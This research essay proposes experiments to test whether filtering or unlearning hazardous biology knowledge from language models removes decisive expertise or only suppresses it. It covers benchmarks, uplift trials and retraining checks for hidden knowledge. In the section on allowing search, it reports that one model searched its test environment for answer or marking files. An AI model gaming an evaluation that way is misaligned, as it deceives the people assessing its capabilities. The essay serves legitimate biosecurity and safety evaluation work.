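Trials that compare novices using a model with novices using none put a rough limit on the effect of removing hazardous knowledge. If a model without that knowledge is at least as useful as no model, removal can lower a novice's performance by no more than the full model's uplift. In the laboratory trial, that uplift was about 14 percentage points for cell culture, and for the core sequence the upper end of its 95% interval was about seven points. On the computer-based problems, the uplift was about 12 points, or more than two-thirds of the novices' accuracy with models. In mid-2025, removal could therefore have done much more to weaken novices' answers to written problems than to stop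 them from finishing laboratory work.

The effect of removal could be anywhere from zero to this ceiling. The models also helped by reading sources, reasoning and writing code, and novices in the computer study had a research tool that searched the web. A filtered model might still provide much of that help.

The ceiling would be too low if removing hazardous knowledge left a model that confidently gives wrong answers, because using such a model could be worse than using none. The Scale AI and SecureBio researchers think that misleading answers may often obstruct misuse more than refusals do. Misleading answers would be an unreliable safeguard, however, and would also mislead honest scientists.

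Stronger models may also raise the ceiling. Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and the METR article proposes repeating such trials about every six months. The first one cost $1.9 million, but most of that was a fixed cost, and adding another model for participants to use would be simple. Finding enough participants would be harder, because a trial comparing a matched pair would usually need to detect a smaller difference than the one between a model and no model, and 153 people were already too few to measure that one well.

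## How to test whether removal takes away useful expertise

An average score can mislead as a matter of arithmetic, so an experiment should test whether it does mislead for the removal methods that developers use. The claim that a small drop in the score can hide a large loss of decisive knowledge needs a separate test from the claim that a large drop can hide a small loss.

Testing both halves would take two filters, because one filter produces only one drop. The narrow filter would remove only text directly about weapons and should barely change the average, while the broad one would also remove related science. Researchers would compare each filtered model with the same unfiltered model.

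### A model with something to lose

The unfiltered model must have real expertise to lose, unlike the unfiltered models in Anthropic's experiment and *Deep Ignorance*. A sensible rule would be to continue only if the model beats human specialists on a hard test.

The model used for this test need not be among the largest. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared 13 open-weight models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), which has 100 questions about laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider open to misuse. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, all above the 31% needed to beat the median expert. One of them was OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model from 2025, so a model of that size can pass the entry test even after OpenAI's filtering.

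Training would still be expensive. Beam was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, and a study with two filters would need three such runs. Branching the models from one half-trained model would cost less, but Rathi and Radford found that filtering is much less effective when it starts late. Removable modules like those Anthropic and AE Studio have researched could provide both versions from one run, but the result would apply to modules, not filters.

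All versions should go through the same later training, without any training to refuse, because a refusal doesn't show what a model knows. SecureBio, which wrote the HPCT, found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the test's questions.

### Grading the questions first

Before testing any model, experts would grade each question separately for difficulty, rarity, hazard and availability elsewhere. Researchers can measure all of these except hazard. They can measure difficulty by the share of specialists who get the question wrong, and rarity by how many training documents contain the answer, which the developer can count. To measure availability, they can give people a few hours with internet access but no model and see how many find the answer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices working this way got 10.4% of the HPCT questions right, so few of its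 answers are easy for a novice to find.

Grading hazard takes judgment. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful example of how to do it, a set of 542 biology prompts. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. The prompts fall into three sets: 249 on the narrow topics most relevant to a catastrophe, 149 on research that is legitimate but open to misuse, and 144 that any model should answer. Labels also record how skilled the person asking appears to be.

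BioTIER tests whether a model refuses, so a study of removal would also have to grade the answers for correctness. It would need a separate rating of how hard each answer is to find. BioTIER partly accounts for this by putting commonly known facts about dangerous subjects in the harmless set, but it does not record how hard the other answers are to find.

Questions that test decisive knowledge would form the decisive tier, and researchers should fix this list before the test. Otherwise, someone could decide after seeing the results that whichever answers the model lost were the important ones. The experts should also grade independently at first, so that readers can see how far they agree.

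The tier has to be fairly large. If the unfiltered model got 80% of 100 decisive questions right and the filtered model 50%, the difference would have a standard error of

√((0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 100) ≈ 6.4 points.

A 30-point loss would be obvious, but one of less than about 13 points could be due to the choice of questions.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a ready-made source of hard questions. In 2025, Ho and Berg described it as an exception among public tests of biological risk, most of which had become too easy for leading models. The VCT covers practical laboratory virology, especially diagnosing failed experiments, and excludes openly hazardous material.

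In the usual format, each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model scores only if it selects every true one and no false one. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right 6% of the time and a ten-statement question 0.1% of the time. Both are far below the 25% expected from guessing on WMDP, which leaves more room for scores to fall if the model loses knowledge.

*Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) gives the early results, from when the test had 322 questions. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Anthropic published scores for its own models in September. Reflection AI used the 107 questions without images from a revised version with 279 questions.

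| Who took the test | Version | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialities | Original | 22.1% |
| OpenAI's o3 | Original | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | Original | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's updated setup | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's updated setup | 58% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic's updated setup | 59% |
| Expert virologists | Revised, text only | 21.1% |
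| Beam | Revised, text only | 52% |
| GLM-5.2, an open-weight model | Revised, text only | 56.4% |

The best models score more than twice as high as the experts but still miss over 40% of the questions. A drop would be easy to see, and the test is still hard enough to distinguish between strong models.

Small differences in score are harder to interpret. When Anthropic updated its software for running the test, the score for Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and the score for Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order even though the models had not changed. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. They are about as large as the 2.9-point drop on WMDP that Chen and colleagues reported for their filter, so researchers would have to test a matched pair several times on identical software.

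The strict marking also exaggerates small losses. If a model judges each of a question's six statements correctly 90% of the time, independently, it will get the whole question right 53% of the time. At 85% per statement, that falls to 38%. A 15-point drop on the VCT might therefore reflect a much smaller loss of knowledge than the same drop on WMDP. Researchers should record the answer to every statement as well as the final mark. The novice study similarly counted how many selections a person would have to change to reach the correct set.

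The VCT would not be enough on its own because it leaves out openly hazardous material, so a narrow filter might not lower scores on it. The HPCT is closer to the knowledge that developers want to remove, and a third SecureBio test, World Class Biology, covers knowledge that only a few leading experts have. Using all three would help separate losses of hazardous knowledge from losses of rare knowledge, but experts would still have to grade how decisive each question is.

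### Marking by the errors that matter

World Class Biology also provides a useful example of how to mark answers. Its 96 questions require written answers, and each has a marking scheme that lists the points an answer must contain and the errors it must avoid. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% and Beam scored 37.9%. A score of 14% is enough to beat the average biologist with a doctorate.

For a study of removal, the list of forbidden errors would contain those that would make a project fail. Markers who did not know which model had written an answer would record whether it was correct, whether it contained a fatal error, and whether a colleague with a search engine could have corrected that error. The last item distinguishes a slip from a lack of decisive knowledge. Reflection AI had three language models mark the World Class Biology answers. This method is cheap enough to use on thousands of answers,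 but human experts should mark at least a sample of them and every answer in the decisive tier.

Tests should count fatal errors separately, because a weighted mark can hide them. In its own trial, Reflection AI based 80% of each laboratory plan's mark on 14 weighted points and 20% on how far the plan got through the required sequence. A plan that failed at one late, essential step could still earn most of the marks.

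### Checking whether knowledge is gone or suppressed

The study could also include models that have undergone unlearning, whose knowledge may be suppressed rather than removed. Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a way to check this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*

1. Choose facts that the model should have lost, such that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the others.
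2. Split them at random into two parts.
3. Retrain the unlearned model on the first part.
4. Test it on the second part.

The retraining contains no information about the second part, so if the model's score on that part rises well above chance, the knowledge must still have been in the model, and the retraining only got the model to use it again.

Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Removal is complete only if the weights would have been the same, apart from random variation in training, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols,

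I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use the score on the second part as an estimate.

They tested RMU and two other unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts included dates of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without questions that overlapped or tested skills. Each time, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They measured the result by

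recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after the same retraining).

Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% for facts the model had learned in its original training, counting only versions that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. On the historical dates, RMU failed even when applied strongly enough to reduce accuracy on other material to 25%.

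Most of the knowledge came back, but the recovery rate somewhat overstates how much because it does not correct for guessing. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions and the unlearned one recovered to 52.8%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the guess-corrected scores would be 46.7% and 37.1%, a ratio of 79%. A model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%.

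The exception was a set of invented birthdays that the researchers added to the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35% on these, though RMU's was still high. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so the two methods may have removed almost all knowledge of them. This is further evidence that tests on facts added by fine-tuning can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

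If a model's score recovers after retraining, that is strong evidence that the knowledge was hidden, but a score that stays low does not prove that the knowledge is gone. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others. In a stress test, the researchers made a model hide the birthdays of particular people while still giving those of others. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, so the check detected one fairly selective kind of hiding.

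The more serious limit of the retraining test is that it only works if the facts are independent of one another. Someone who learns to diagnose one failed experiment becomes better at diagnosing others, so retraining on some troubleshooting questions could teach a model to answer the rest rather than restore what it already knew.

With a matched pair of models, one filtered and one unlearned, researchers could give the filtered model the same retraining and measure how much it improves on the second part. That improvement estimates how much a model can learn or infer from the first part. If the unlearned model improves more, the extra gain probably comes from hidden knowledge, though the comparison depends on the filter having caught nearly all the relevant text.

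Researchers could retrain the model on ordinary removed facts and test it on decisive ones, which would resemble an attacker who has the textbooks but lacks the crucial details. They also need to split the decisive facts at random, retraining on some and testing on the rest, because a model might suppress ordinary and decisive facts differently.

Later work supports testing what knowledge returns rather than how quickly it returns. Deeb and Roger had objected that no one knows how many training steps would indicate hidden knowledge. Rosati and colleagues found that relearning speed is unreliable, which strengthens that objection. The Wikipedia experiment in *Deep Ignorance* follows a similar logic to the split.

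### Allowing search

Evaluators should test every model with and without a search tool. If the unfiltered model leads by 30 points without search but by only five with it, the filtered model can find most of what the filter removed, and having that knowledge in the model was not decisive for anyone with such a tool. If the lead remains large with search, evaluators should be able to tell from the search records whether the answers were impossible to find or the filtered model did not know what to look for.

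The test should not give the model the relevant passage, as the open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* did. The questions must also not be available online. A few participants in the novice study found questions from two public tests on the web, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early. Models may look for shortcuts too. During a DNA design task, Beam searched its test environment for files whose names suggested marking schemes or expected answers, but found nothing useful.

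### Three groups of people

The last step is to find out whether the difference between the models matters to people using them. Researchers would randomly assign participants to use the internet alone, the internet with the filtered model, or the internet with the unfiltered model. Participants with a model would not know which one they had. The result of most interest is the share of the model's help that filtering took away:

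share of uplift removed = (S_unfiltered − S_filtered) / (S_unfiltered − S_internet),

where each S is a group's success rate. If the groups succeeded 30%, 25% and 10% of the time, in the order unfiltered, filtered and internet only, filtering would have removed a quarter of the uplift. When the unfiltered model barely helps, the denominator is close to zero and the result means little.

The task therefore has to be one where a good model improves people's results. Reflection AI's trial shows what can go wrong. The company gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan laboratory work on a known dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Seventeen scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but most of that gap was due to one Kimi user who scored 56. The two models had scored 60% and 61% on the HPCT.

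Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material help. The zeros are some evidence for that, at least for a five-hour task, but the trial could not measure uplift without an internet-only group. It also could not have detected a filter's effect, because participants had almost no success for a filter to reduce. People with some laboratory training would be better participants for this purpose, because when they fail, a missing fact is more likely to be the reason.

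The tasks should be harmless, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, but the filter must have removed knowledge that the tasks need. If a filter removes only text about weapons and the participants grow ordinary cells, the trial will show no difference, because growing those cells doesn't require the removed text. One solution is to filter a harmless field, such as a branch of medicine, after experts have identified its decisive knowledge in the same way. Researchers could then publish everything. They would learn whether average scores mislead in that field, but not whether a particular weapons filter works.

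### What each half predicts

| Measure | A small drop hides a large loss (narrow filter) | A large drop hides a small loss (broad filter) | The average is a fair guide (either filter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | Falls slightly | Falls close to chance | Falls by any amount |
| Decisive tier | Falls close to chance | Hardly changes | Falls in proportion |
| Fatal errors | Rise sharply | Hardly change | Rise in proportion |
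| Share of uplift removed | Most | Little | Close to the share of the guess-corrected score lost |

Researchers would have to define "small" and "large" drops in advance. For example, a small drop might mean losing less than a tenth of the guess-corrected score, and a large one more than half. The first half of the argument would fail for the narrow filter if scores on the decisive tier and people's success both hardly changed. The second half would fail for the broad filter if scores on the decisive tier fell sharply along with everything else and most of the uplift disappeared.

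Some results would not clearly support either half. If scores on the decisive tier fell sharply but people succeeded as often as before, either they found the knowledge elsewhere or the experts had misjudged which knowledge was decisive. If those scores held steady but people succeeded less often, the filter had probably damaged something the questions did not measure, such as the ability to diagnose problems.

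### How many people it would take

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If 10% of those with the unfiltered model completed a difficult project and 5% of those with the filtered model did, n would be about 430. Three groups would need nearly 1,300 people, more than eight times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. On the same schedule of 39 four-hour sessions each, that is about 200,000 hours in the laboratory.

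Other outcomes need fewer people.

| Outcome | Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the whole project | 7.5% against 10% | 2,000 |
| Completing the whole project | 5% against 10% | 430 |
| Completing one intermediate step | 55.3% against 68.8% | 200 |
| Solving computer-based problems, 20 per person | 11% against 17% | 75 |
| Fatal errors in a written plan | 6.6 against 4.3 | 27 |

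The intermediate step uses the cell culture results from the trial by Hong and colleagues, and the last row uses the error counts from Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview. In both trials, the groups differed more in the assistance they had than a filter might cause. The last two rows also depend on assumptions. For the computer-based problems, the assumption is a correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, because some people are better than others. This makes 20 answers from one person worth only about seven independent ones. For the written plans, the assumption is that the number of errors varies between people with a standard deviation of three.

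The second half of the argument, that success will change little, is harder to confirm because a small trial can show no difference even when one exists. If the true success rate is 10% with either model, each group would need about 620 people to have an 80% chance of ruling out a difference of five points in either direction.

A realistic study would therefore use computer-based problems and written plans for the main comparison, with a smaller laboratory trial of one or two intermediate steps. If success depends on how several steps combine, a difference found at an intermediate step can disappear by the end of the project, and another can appear only at the end, where the trial would not detect it. The trial should test the steps where the experts think the decisive knowledge lies.

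### Who could hold the questions

An attacker would learn what to look for from a list of decisive questions, even without the answers. Reflection AI's advisers left several key points out of their marking scheme for this reason. This made the scheme safer to handle, but a plan could then lack something essential without losing marks. A study of removal could not leave out such points, because they are the ones it most needs to test.

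Marshall and colleagues propose giving vetted biosecurity researchers access to the most dangerous set so they can test what a model can still do after removal. A government institute or an organisation such as SecureBio could hold the questions, run the models itself and publish only the score for each tier. The developer would not need to see the questions, but it would have to let the tester run its unfiltered model, which is hazardous if it is as expert as the study requires.

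According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a developer that will not share its model could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model got a stated result on a specified test, without revealing the weights or the training data. Such proofs still require a lot of computation for large models, and they cannot show that a model has no hazardous capability. They would also do little to keep the questions secret if the developer still had to run the model on them.

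Most of the work would have to use harmless questions, so researchers need to know whether the results also apply to hazardous ones. Among models that haven't undergone removal, GLM-5.2 and Beam came near the top of Reflection AI's comparison on both the VCT, which avoids openly hazardous material, and the HPCT, which concentrates on the most worrying pathogens. This is only limited reassurance, because removal could mean that performance on harmless questions no longer predicts performance on hazardous ones, as with WMDP.

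Researchers could test this without training a new model for each comparison. They could apply a dozen unlearning methods, at various strengths, to one expert model and send the modified versions to whoever holds the hazardous questions. If the versions whose scores fell most on the harmless decisive tier also fell most on the hazardous one, the harmless questions would be a reasonable substitute for judging unlearning. Researchers would still have to run both tests on a few filtered models, because filtering and unlearning may not remove the same things.
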